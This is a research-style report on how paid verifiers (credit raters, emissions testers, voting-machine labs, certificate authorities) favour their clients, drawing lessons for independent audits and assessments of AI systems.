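Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's rules out causes that would have affected both agencies, such as a change in the economy.

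S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year to an issuer in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring high fees, where S&P had most to gain, and for bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer had most at stake. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

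S&P's ratings moved towards Moody's, but the benchmark cannot show which agency had been right. Investors can have their own reasons to want harsh ratings, so S&P may have been too strict before 1974. Finding out would require comparing both agencies' ratings with later defaults.

*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compares ratings from before and after 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, made its rules rely more on ratings from selected agencies and made it harder for new agencies to enter the market. It reports that companies with a given rating defaulted more often afterwards. Companies that started with a Baa rating, the lowest category of investment grade, were 19% more likely to fall into speculative grade if they got that rating after the change.

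This supports Cole and Cooley's argument that the problem is the use of ratings in regulation. But S&P had changed who paid for its ratings only a year earlier, so it is hard to separate the two causes with a before-and-after comparison. This is less of a problem for Jiang and colleagues' study, because the SEC's rules applied to both Moody's and S&P.

### When a downgrade costs the client money

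More recent evidence comes from performance-sensitive debt, loans whose interest rate depends on a measure of the borrower's financial health. In many of these loans the measure is a credit rating, and the contract lists the interest rate for each grade. Under a $2.25 billion credit line that Walt Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year.

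Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, used such differences to test whether agencies spare their clients expensive downgrades. They studied 1,988 loans from 2000 to 2016. In an average quarter, agencies downgraded 2.6% of borrowers. When a downgrade would have added one standard deviation more to a borrower's interest rate (about 0.12 percentage points), it was 0.67 percentage points less likely, a reduction of about 25%.

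A company that expects to do well might choose a loan with steep penalties for a downgrade, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared each loan with itself over time, as its borrower moved between grades, and found an even larger effect. When the penalties depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings, steeper penalties did not make downgrades rarer. The agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when the client was one of their more profitable ones or when their own rating decided the interest rate.

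S&P and Moody's had meanwhile settled with the US Department of Justice over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the pattern. When the rating agency had a stronger conflict of interest, the banks that made the loans charged more and sold the loans more often, but later buyers did not demand the same premium. So the harm fell mostly on the less informed buyers, who resemble the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model.

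Borrowers paid for all these ratings, so the study cannot show what an agency with a different payer would have done. It does show that under the issuer-pays model, the pressure on the agency varies with how much the client stands to lose. An AI developer that fails verification could lose a product launch.

### Competition between rating agencies

Politicians and regulators often expect more competition to improve ratings. Researchers could test this when Fitch, long a minor agency, expanded faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

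Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's rose where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a rise of one step on the rating scale for about one company in five, or about one in nine when they compared each company with itself over time. The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

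Opinion shopping probably doesn't explain this result, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced future profits and so gave the agencies less reason to protect their reputations. Reputation was already a weak restraint, since many bonds get their first rating 10 or even 20 years before they mature.

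In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding. They allowed for unobserved differences between industries that might have influenced both Fitch's growth and the ratings, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such influences, so the disagreement is about whether their statistical controls were adequate. No control can fully make up for the fact that Fitch did not choose its industries at random.

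Competition has also helped in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after a second agency entered, and other research in which competition improved stock analysts' work. Stock analysts make short-term predictions and earn their money indirectly from the investors who use those predictions, whereas bond raters get slower feedback and earn theirs from the companies they rate.

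The SEC study attributes ratings inflation to too little competition. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, although they seem opposed, because an agency whose position depends on regulation can survive many bad ratings.

Even where agencies publish ratings without the issuer's consent, issuers can influence which ratings buyers see. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tend to favour the company, and that issuers often delay less favourable ratings until after the sale. Both patterns are strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. Bonds with flattering ratings default more often, though in this market buyers notice and demand higher interest. Because unfavourable results can be delayed, a rule that all results must be published would need a deadline before the sale or, for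 an AI system, before release.

### Investor-paid agencies are not clearly better

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Ratings were not consistently stricter or more accurate under either way of paying, although investor-paid ratings should be better if issuers' money is the main cause of bad ratings. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate.

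Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several steps at once, but it also reversed itself more often. Markets reacted more strongly when issuer-paid agencies changed a rating.

This is good evidence that the payer alone does not determine quality, but weaker evidence that the payer has no effect, because the agencies differ in other ways and only one of them charged investors. S&P's ratings might be even better if investors paid for them. Agencies can also influence each other, and Herpfer and Maturana cite research suggesting that investor-paid agencies discipline issuer-paid ones. Jiang and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of payment better because it follows one agency before and after its payer changed.

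Payment by investors creates its own conflicts of interest, as Mandel argued. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li describe an experiment in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. The students gave a company higher ratings when they knew an important client had invested in it, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company had sophisticated investors, who might notice it.

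The students were not professional analysts and had no careers at stake, but the situation has occurred in practice. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned the rating agency Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. Egan-Jones had claimed not to know whether clients held positions for or against particular securities, but some of its staff did know, and at least three times the information reached its founder and main analyst. The SEC's case concerned these statements and did not establish that the ratings were biased.

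An insurer or a customer who pays for an AI test could also have a stake in the result. An insurer might want a harsh result to justify a higher premium, and a customer that has already built its business on a model might not want bad news.

### Car emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions and sets the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere between 2007 and 2010. A garage earns the same fee whether the car passes or fails. But drivers choose their garage, and most garages also sell repairs and servicing. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage for the next year's test, and a loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars a year.

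*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, the share of cars that passed rose by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

Cars in crowded neighbourhoods might simply be cleaner. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's model, age and mileage and for its neighbourhood, and the effect remained. They also looked for patterns that only a fight for customers would explain:

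- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition had a clear effect on cars from model year 2000 or earlier, but almost none on newer ones. Federal guidelines made the test easier to cheat on the older cars.
- Newly opened garages responded about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting the price.
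- Luxury cars did not benefit from competition. Their owners are less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates, because nobody tested the cars a second time. Their estimate also covers only the extra leniency from one more rival. Earlier studies that they cite, mostly of an older type of test, estimate that fraud lets 20% to 50% of bad cars pass. Garages evidently also cheat for reasons other than competition. The state does check them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, after which 66 facilities lost their licences and 109 had them suspended.

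The New York evidence is relevant to proposals to fix a verifier's fee in advance. A fixed fee stops the verifier from earning more now for a particular result, but the verifier still has a financial reason to favor the party it examines if that party can take its future business elsewhere.

### From factories and bonds to AI

Across these industries, verifiers tend to favour whoever can send them more business. The evidence is strongest for changing how verifiers are chosen, paid and checked all at once, because only the Gujarat trial randomised a reform and compared the verifiers' reports with independent measurements. The best evidence on payment alone comes from S&P's switch, which had a moderate effect limited to certain bonds. The New York data suggest that letting clients choose their verifier does damage even when the fee is fixed. More competition makes this worse when clients want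 leniency and mistakes take a long time to discover, though the bond evidence for that is disputed.

Mistakes in AI assessment come to light slowly, more like those in bond rating than those in emissions testing. AI assessment also lacks several conditions that made the Gujarat reform possible.

Most AI tests have no agreed limit, so a regulator could not say exactly which reports were false. It also could not look for suspicious clusters of results just below a limit, which is a cheap way to decide where to send back-checkers.

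Repeating an AI test should in some respects be easier than measuring smoke again. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model and its safeguards, a second tester can run the same questions as often as needed. But developers update their systems and control who gets access to them. And if the second tester finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the second may just have searched harder, so the finding wouldn't show that the first was dishonest. Back-checks would work best on tests with a fixed procedure and a numerical score, and worst on open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour.

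An evaluator that does few assessments is less likely to face a back-check. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, the team has a 96% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, an evaluator that assesses three AI models a year would have only a 49% chance. Regulators could back-check every important assessment instead, but they would need enough qualified people who did not already work for the developer or the first evaluator. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use.

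The Gujarat regulator already had the power to close plants and used it against the worst polluters. An accurate report on an AI model will change little if nobody can delay the model's release or impose a penalty.

A regulator with enough money and legal authority could assign AI evaluators and pay them from a central pool before anyone agrees on numerical limits. But the Gujarat trial tested assignment and central payment only in combination with back-checks, so its 80% fall in false reports doesn't show how well those two measures would work alone.

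## Independent code reviews of certified voting machines

Laboratories tested and approved American voting machines, and computer scientists with no ties to those laboratories later examined some of the same machines. Nobody planned this as an experiment, but any serious faults the scientists found in approved machines give a rough idea of what the laboratories missed.

### How a machine gets certified

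American states decide which voting machines to use. The federal government writes voluntary guidelines, which most states have made binding by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)* (2003) traces the arrangement to 1990, when the Federal Election Commission issued the first standards and an association of state election directors began choosing laboratories to test machines against them. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress authorised $3.65 billion to replace old machines and otherwise improve elections, and created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to oversee testing.

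Many states bought touch-screen machines that recorded votes only in computer memory. Voters saw their choices on the screen but could not tell whether the machine had stored the same ones.

Under the EAC, certification works like this:

1. A committee under the director of NIST recommends guidelines, and the EAC adopts them.
2. NIST inspects a laboratory's methods and staff and, if satisfied, recommends it to the EAC.
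3. The EAC checks other matters, such as the laboratory's conflict-of-interest policy, and votes on whether to accredit it.
4. A manufacturer chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it to test one version of a voting system.
5. The EAC reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to certify that version. A changed version needs a further review.
6. States may run their own tests before counties buy the system.

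AI testing has no oversight as elaborate as that for voting machine testing. Two public bodies, NIST and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, oversee the laboratory that tests the machines. In *Testimony Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission*, Hancock (2007) told the commissioners that they had to do their own checks even after NIST had finished. But the laboratory's income still comes from the companies whose products it tests.

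### The laboratory that could not show its work

Ciber, an information technology company, had tested the software of most of the country's electronic voting systems, but no federal body had inspected the company until 2006. That July the Election Assistance Commission started an interim programme to accredit laboratories before the November elections. Its assessor, Steven Freeman, spent a week in Huntsville, Alabama, examining Ciber and its partner Wyle, which tested hardware.

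In *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, Freeman (2006) found that Ciber had no standard test methods. Its staff used tests that the manufacturer had written, or made up new ones for each product. Their reports had too little detail for a reader to tell whether they had finished the work. When Freeman compared Ciber's reports with Wyle's, he found tests that neither laboratory had run because each expected the other to. Ciber's director of testing told him that the parent company did not allow enough staff time for quality control.

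Ciber's failings look more like the skipped work in Cole and Cooley's model, or ordinary understaffing, than like selling passing results, which nobody accused it of. Freeman's report is not enough to tell which of the first two it was. In either case, a manufacturer that only needed the approval had little reason to complain.

In August 2006, the EAC accredited Wyle and a third laboratory, SysTest, but not Ciber. In September it told Ciber to develop standardised tests and stop relying on manufacturers' suggested test plans, according to a chronology in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* by the commission's executive director, Wilkey (2007). Freeman went back in December and found improvements but also unfinished work. On 1 February, Wilkey (2007) sent Ciber a letter listing 31 items, a few of which needed no action. Ciber still had to supply a method for testing security,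 a procedure for testing the accuracy of vote counts, and records showing that its test engineers were qualified. It had also admitted that it was unaware of many federal requirements because it had assumed Wyle would cover them.

The public first learned of this on 4 January 2007, when Drew (2007) reported it in the New York Times article *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*. Freeman's visit had taken place more than five months earlier, and the country had held a general election since then. In *Release of assessment reports and other documentation*, Wilkey (2007) explained that the EAC and NIST had thought it improper to publish papers from an unfinished assessment. The EAC posted the papers on 26 January, a day after learning that Ciber had already given them to someone else.

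New York State, one of the parties relying on Ciber's work, had a $3 million contract with the company to test machines it was considering buying. A consultant to the state had criticised Ciber's security test plan in September, without access to the EAC's findings. New York halted the testing in January, Computerwoche reported, while the EAC was still declining to release its audit.

Ciber's spokeswoman told Drew that the tests were sound and that the company "did not document to the E.A.C.'s liking" everything it did. Outsiders cannot check this because undocumented tests leave nothing to examine. Freeman also found tests that neither laboratory had run, which counts against her defence. Ciber's approvals were therefore poor evidence, but the case does not show that the approved machines miscounted, because the EAC did not investigate whether Ciber's weaknesses had caused faults in particular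 machines.

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) ended Ciber's application in June 2007. It told state officials that the reason was an unreported change in key staff, two of whom had moved to Wyle (Election Assistance Commission, 2007). In May 2008 Ciber passed NIST's full review, and the EAC then accredited it. According to the EAC, Ciber's most important new document was a table matching its test procedures to the requirements in the guidelines. Oversight eventually forced a weak laboratory to improve, but the EAC treated the problem as a private matter between itself and the laboratory while voters used the machines.

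### Diebold's code on the open internet

The first outside review appeared three years before Freeman's visit. Code for a touch-screen machine made by Diebold, whose voting systems were in use in 37 states, had turned up on the internet, so researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities could read it without a contract or Diebold's permission. They had almost 50,000 lines of code, the latest from April 2002, but no voting machine and none of the software that added up the results centrally.

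Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues concluded in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004, first released in July 2003) that the voting system they examined was unfit for a general election. The machine's identity checks were so weak that a voter could cast extra votes or use functions meant for officials. The programmers had left out encryption in some places and misused it in others, so an insider could change records or work out how people had voted. Kohno and colleagues also saw no sign of a process to stop a single programmer from adding a harmful change.

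Diebold's *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) objected that the researchers had run an old version on an ordinary computer. Diebold did not connect its voting machines to the internet, and poll workers carried the official results on memory cards, so a change to results in transit would show up. The company also argued that a rogue programmer would need help from its quality-control staff, the testing laboratories, election observers and poll workers. Some of these objections were reasonable, since attacking a machine in a polling place is harder than attacking code in an office. The argument that the laboratories were a safeguard was much weaker, as Freeman's assessment would show.

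Diebold also had a fair complaint about independence. In *Response To JHU Prof's Disclosure With VoteHere*, Diebold (2003) pointed out that Avi Rubin, one of the four researchers, had a financial interest in a competitor and sat on its advisory board during the study.

Having other people review the machines was the best answer to both objections, because Rubin's stake in a rival cannot explain their results. Maryland commissioned two further analyses and Ohio commissioned one. Kohno and colleagues report that all three supported their original findings, and that many of the faults were still present in newer versions, including machines that Maryland had just bought. One team reproduced some of the attacks in a mock election.

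### California reviews every system it can get

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired the University of California to examine voting systems that the state had already approved. Her office published the reports and the contract. Separate teams read the source code, attacked the machines and studied the documents for each of three systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Another team tested whether voters with disabilities could use the systems. The reviewers saw confidential material that had not been leaked. In exchange they accepted strict conditions, such as keeping the material in a secured facility on computers with no outside connection.

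*Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) reported that the attacking teams compromised all three voting systems. A summary quoted in *California source code study results* (Rubin, 2007) said that Diebold's software had "serious design flaws that have led directly to specific vulnerabilities". *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) found that many attacks on Hart's system would be extremely hard to detect and correct.

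The Diebold review can be compared directly with the laboratories' work because Ciber had tested and recommended the same version of the central software. *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) found that Ciber's report was 16 pages long, consisted mostly of generalities drawn from the federal standards, and gave no basis for judging what Ciber had tested. Wyle's reports were much better, but Wyle stated that it had not tested whether the machines protected votes against improper changes during an election. Ciber's report did not show whether Ciber had tested this.

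Hoke and Kettyle also found mismatches between what Diebold had submitted for approval and what it supplied afterwards:

- The security rules that Diebold had filed with Ciber were much stricter than the ones in its manuals for election officials. Ciber had judged the product on the assumption of precautions that counties may never have heard of.
- The system that Diebold supplied for the review differed from the one California had certified. It included an uncertified component, and many of its security settings were off. Hoke and Kettyle did not inspect the counties' own systems, but the differences made them question whether customers were consistently getting the certified version.
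- Part of Diebold's technical file on security was a chapter copied from a 1995 Microsoft guide to an older operating system than the one on the system supplied for the review.

Vendors and county officials told a public hearing that the review had ignored real-world precautions (Harmon, 2007, *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review*). They were right about the method, since Bishop's teams had deliberately made no allowance for locks, seals or alert poll workers. Blaze (2007), who had read source code for the project, replied that the attacks had worked because the machines' built-in protections failed. Without working protections, a county depends entirely on its staff following procedures, some of which were missing from Diebold's manuals.

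The reviewers themselves complained that they had too little time. The work ran from 31 May to 20 July, and Diebold's technical files, nearly 1,000 pages, arrived a week before the deadline. *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes Bishop calling lack of time the main problem with the study. More time would probably have turned up more faults.

Rubin wanted the reports to end the use of these machines. Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems on 3 August and immediately restored it with conditions. Polling places could generally have only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine, and officials had to take any machine that crashed out of service and check all of its votes by hand. A total ban would have sent counties looking for new equipment six months before a presidential primary. A fourth manufacturer, ES&S, agreed to take part only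 in late June, too late for testing. Bowen also withdrew approval from its system and restored it, with conditions, only after a separate review. California did not finally decertify the former Diebold systems until August 2019.

### Georgia's machines and the federal advisory of 2022

On Georgia's current machines, voters choose candidates on a touch screen, and the device prints a sheet listing their choices in words and in a QR code. A scanner then counts the votes from the code, which voters cannot read. The EAC had certified the system, made by Dominion Voting Systems (now Liberty Vote).

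Voters and campaigners suing the state of Georgia obtained a device through the court for their expert, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, who had also worked on California's Diebold review. He and Drew Springall of Auburn University had the device for 12 weeks, without its source code. They finished *Security Analysis of Georgia's ImageCast X Ballot Marking Devices* in July 2021, and the judge sealed it. They found that the devices did not adequately protect administrative functions or check that their software was genuine, and that tampering with a county's central computer could spread to them. An attacker could make a device print a QR code that did not match the voter's choices.

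The judge let Halderman share the report with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In June 2022 CISA published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities and recommended precautions. CISA said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. The report itself did not become public until June 2023, almost two years after Halderman and Springall finished it.

Dominion commissioned a response from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which judged the attacks impractical under real election conditions. MITRE assumed that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. In Coffee County, Georgia, however, local officials had helped outsiders copy election software in January 2021. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, put off installing Dominion's updated software until after the 2024 election, saying that updating every machine would take too long.

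No vendor volunteered access for these reviews. Kohno and colleagues relied on a leak, Halderman on a court order, and Bowen on her power to take a system off the market. An AI regulator without such a power would have to accept whatever access the developer offered.

### Was an election altered?

The reviewers were not looking for evidence that anyone had changed an election result, and none of them found any. A code review shows what an attacker could do, but investigators need the machines and ballots from an actual election to find out whether somebody did it.

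The Congressional Research Service recorded in 2003 that there were no demonstrated cases of computer tampering in public elections. This is weak reassurance about paperless machines, because a successful attack might leave no trace. Georgia had better evidence after the 2020 presidential election, when its counties counted about five million paper ballots by hand and confirmed the winner. The hand count is good evidence that the scanners did not misreport the outcome, whatever faults the software had. It would not catch a device that printed the wrong name on a ballot the voter did not read.

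### Software independence

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed in 2006 that voting systems should not need perfect software. They called a system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election outcome. Faulty software in such a system could still produce a wrong winner, but not without leaving evidence that somebody could find.

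A touch-screen machine without paper fails this test because its software writes the only record of the vote. A scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can recount the ballots. Rivest and Wack also described a stronger version of the test, in which officials can both detect a wrong outcome and correct it without holding another election. If officials could only detect the error, they would know that the result was wrong but not who won.

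Software independence makes the quality of the verifier less important. If Ciber misses a fault in a scanner, counting the paper ballots can still correct the result. But somebody has to look at the ballots, and a full count is slow and expensive.

### The risk-limiting audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly chosen paper ballots. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that winner did not win. With a 5% limit, the audit would catch a wrong outcome at least 95% of the time. The 5% is not the probability that the reported outcome is wrong.

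The most efficient type is the ballot-comparison audit:

1. Officials list how many ballots are in each storage box, using their own records and not the voting system's.
2. They export the system's record of how it read each ballot, in a form that lets them find the matching sheet of paper. They fix this record before anyone knows which ballots the audit will select.
3. They choose the risk limit.
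4. At a public meeting, people roll dice to produce a starting number for a published random-number program. Anyone can run the program and get the same list of ballots.
5. Staff fetch those ballots. Auditors read each one by eye and compare it with the machine's record.
6. If the results are strong enough to meet the risk limit, the audit stops. If not, officials draw more ballots. The audit can grow into a full hand count, which then replaces the reported result.

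Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of all ballots cast. A single misread ballot can overstate that lead by at most two votes, by giving the winner a vote that belonged to the loser. If the reported winner actually lost or tied, the machine must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. A random sample of n ballots would then have at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of containing no misread ballots, which falls below 5% at 299 ballots.

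The statistician Philip Stark's published formula adds a small allowance, usually 1.03905, so that one or two harmless errors do not force a huge recount. For risk limit α and margin m, the number of ballots needed when the auditors find no errors is

n = ln α ÷ ln(1 − m ÷ (2 × 1.03905)).

With α at 0.05 and m at 0.02, the formula gives 309.8, so the auditors need 310 ballots. The formula does not include the number of ballots cast, so a county with 20,000 ballots and a state with five million need the same sample size, although slightly fewer ballots could be enough for a very small contest.

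The margin affects the sample size far more. A 10% margin requires 61 ballots, and a 0.5% margin requires 1,244. Errors also increase the sample. If the auditors in the 2% example find one error that overstated the lead by one vote, they need 378 ballots in total, or about 650 if it overstated the lead by two.

Some voting systems cannot match a machine record to an individual paper ballot. With these systems, officials can draw ballots and tally them, as in an opinion poll. At a 2% margin and the same risk limit, this takes about 15,000 ballots on average.

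### What the audit takes for granted

All of this assumes that the paper records what voters wanted. A ballot marked by hand usually does, but when a device prints the ballot, the voter has to read the printout and notice any mistake. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock election in which the devices changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% reported the error to a poll worker. The participants had nothing at stake, so real voters might be more careful. If they are not, an audit could confirm a result that the printers had altered.

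The paper ballots also have to stay unaltered after the vote, because anyone who can swap or remove them in storage can make them match a false count. Officials therefore need seals, guards and records of who handled each box, and they have to check these before the audit starts. They also have to know how many ballots there should be. The audit replaces trust in software with trust in the people who store the ballots, and observers from rival parties can watch those people without knowing how to program.

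### Practice up to 2026

The EAC adopted new guidelines in 2021 that require software independence. Since November 2023 it has accepted new systems for testing only under these guidelines, and in July 2025 it certified the first one, made by Hart. Older certificates stayed valid, so most machines in use were still certified under earlier standards. Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories that test their systems. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the EAC to amend the guidelines to bar counting votes from barcodes, with an exception for voters with disabilities. Georgia had passed a law in 2024 to stop counting votes from QR codes by July 2026.

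Paper records have returned almost everywhere, covering around 98% of votes in the 2024 election, but audits have spread more slowly. Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and several other states have since required or tried them. Many states still check a fixed share of precincts or machines, which can be far too few in a close race and more than necessary in a landslide.

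### Does AI have a paper trail?

The closest AI equivalent to a paper voting record is a log of what users asked and what the model answered. But the developer's own systems usually write this log. If they omit or alter an entry, an auditor who has only the log cannot tell, just as nobody could recount the votes on a paperless voting machine. Business customers can keep their own copies, which an auditor could compare with the developer's log. An auditor can also repeat a test on a stored copy of the model, but this does not show which answers were right.

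Some uses of AI produce independent evidence. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, and a hospital can compare a model's reading of a scan with a later biopsy. An auditor can sample these cases much as election officials sample ballots. If 299 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

The same arithmetic makes rare disasters hard to rule out. To show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in a million, an auditor would need about three million conversations without a single case, and would have to recognise dangerous help on sight. The result would also cover only the kinds of requests people had made so far. Unlike an election, which is over when the audit begins, a model continues to get new users.

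Outside reviews of AI will therefore have to provide more of the checking that paper records allow in elections, though they are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. California's result is informative because the reviewers examined every system they could get in time, not just those that looked suspicious, and all three failed. Bowen would have learned much less from a clean report after seven weeks, since the reviewers might have found faults with more time.

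## The record of web certificate authorities and public logs

Intruders have broken into some certificate authorities (CAs), browser makers have stopped trusting others, and much of the evidence is public. Their history shows how failures by verifiers were discovered and what happened to the verifiers afterwards.

### How an authority vouches for a website

A browser that connects to a bank needs to know that the cryptographic key it receives belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the traffic. The CA settles this in advance:

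1. The bank's server generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The bank sends the public key to a CA and asks for a certificate.
3. The CA checks that the applicant controls the bank's web address, for instance by asking it to place a random number on the site.
4. The CA signs a certificate that ties the address to the public key until an expiry date.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the CA's signature against its root store, the list of CAs it trusts. It also makes the server prove that it holds the private key.

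A browser accepts a certificate for any address from any certificate authority (CA) on its list. DigiNotar, which began as a venture of Dutch notaries, could issue a certificate for google.com even though Google bought its certificates elsewhere. A website can publish the names of the CAs it wants to use, but only CAs check those names, so publishing them does not stop a dishonest or hacked CA.

Every site is therefore exposed to the weakest CA on the list. Suppose a root store holds 100 CAs, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious compromise in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

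### Who oversees the authorities

Browser users rely on CAs and their auditors but don't pay either. Websites choose their CA and usually pay it, although some CAs issue certificates for free. The CA chooses and pays an auditor, who checks it every year against rules that CAs and browser makers have agreed on.

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run the main root stores. They read the audit reports and can remove a CA, and a removed CA has almost nothing to sell. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, does much of this work in public. CAs report their own mistakes on its bug tracker, and anyone can question them there.

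### DigiNotar, 2011

On 1 November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system met the European standards for issuing certificates. On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into the company's web servers. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traces the route from there to the servers that issued certificates. The intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July, and the investigators identified 531 in all.

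DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the false certificates it could find and believed it had contained the incident, but it had missed one for Google's web addresses. In August someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The number is a rough estimate because the investigators counted IP addresses rather than people.

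The public learned of the attack on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google help forum. Chrome showed the warning because it ran an extra check on certificates for Google's addresses. Users of most other sites had no such protection and might have seen no warning.

Investigators could not determine from DigiNotar's own records how many false certificates existed. The company had stored its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Most browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar by about 3 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

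The state of the network was hard to reconcile with a clean audit. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers his team examined. One weak password gave access to every server that issued certificates. In the auditor's defence, the audit certificate was seven months old at the time of the break-in, and an audit of management procedures may not test passwords.

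Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' reports. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla answered that Mozilla had not yet decided. Another participant saw three possible explanations: the standard did not cover DigiNotar's weaknesses, DigiNotar had hidden them, or the auditor had done a bad job. A former auditor in the discussion doubted that Mozilla could ever find out which was true, because only other auditors could judge the work and they had an industry to protect.

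Lucas Adamski proposed a rule that avoids this difficulty because Mozilla would not have to judge the quality of any audit. If a CA passed an audit and was then compromised, Mozilla would refuse its auditor's reports for six months. After a second case the refusal would last a year, and after a third it would be permanent. However, a careful auditor could lose its business through bad luck, and might refuse the CAs that most need scrutiny.

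### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of all valid web certificates in January 2015. That year it emerged that its staff had been issuing test certificates for addresses Symantec did not own, including www.google.com. Some of these certificates had appeared in public logs. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

Those logs helped Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate-monitoring company SSLMate, find more suspicious certificates, which he posted to Mozilla's mailing list on 19 January 2017. Symantec had let four outside companies approve certificates in its name, and one of them, the Korean company CrossCert, had done so without proper checks.

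*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces a proposal in which Google's engineers wrote that the number of certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000 as they questioned Symantec. Investigators confirmed 127 bad certificates from CrossCert, but the larger number seems to cover everything that Symantec's four partners had issued under poor supervision.

Symantec's defence was that it had relied on audits of its partners. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* describes what those audits were worth:

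- CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, so the auditor did not cover all the Symantec roots it could issue under. Symantec noticed only in 2017.
- Certsuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. A later audit found poorly trained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network.
- Certisur had apparently never had an audit against the industry's basic rules for website certificates.

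In *Questions for Symantec*, a public exchange about the case, the company conceded that both it and its auditor, KPMG, had failed to notice that required audits were missing.

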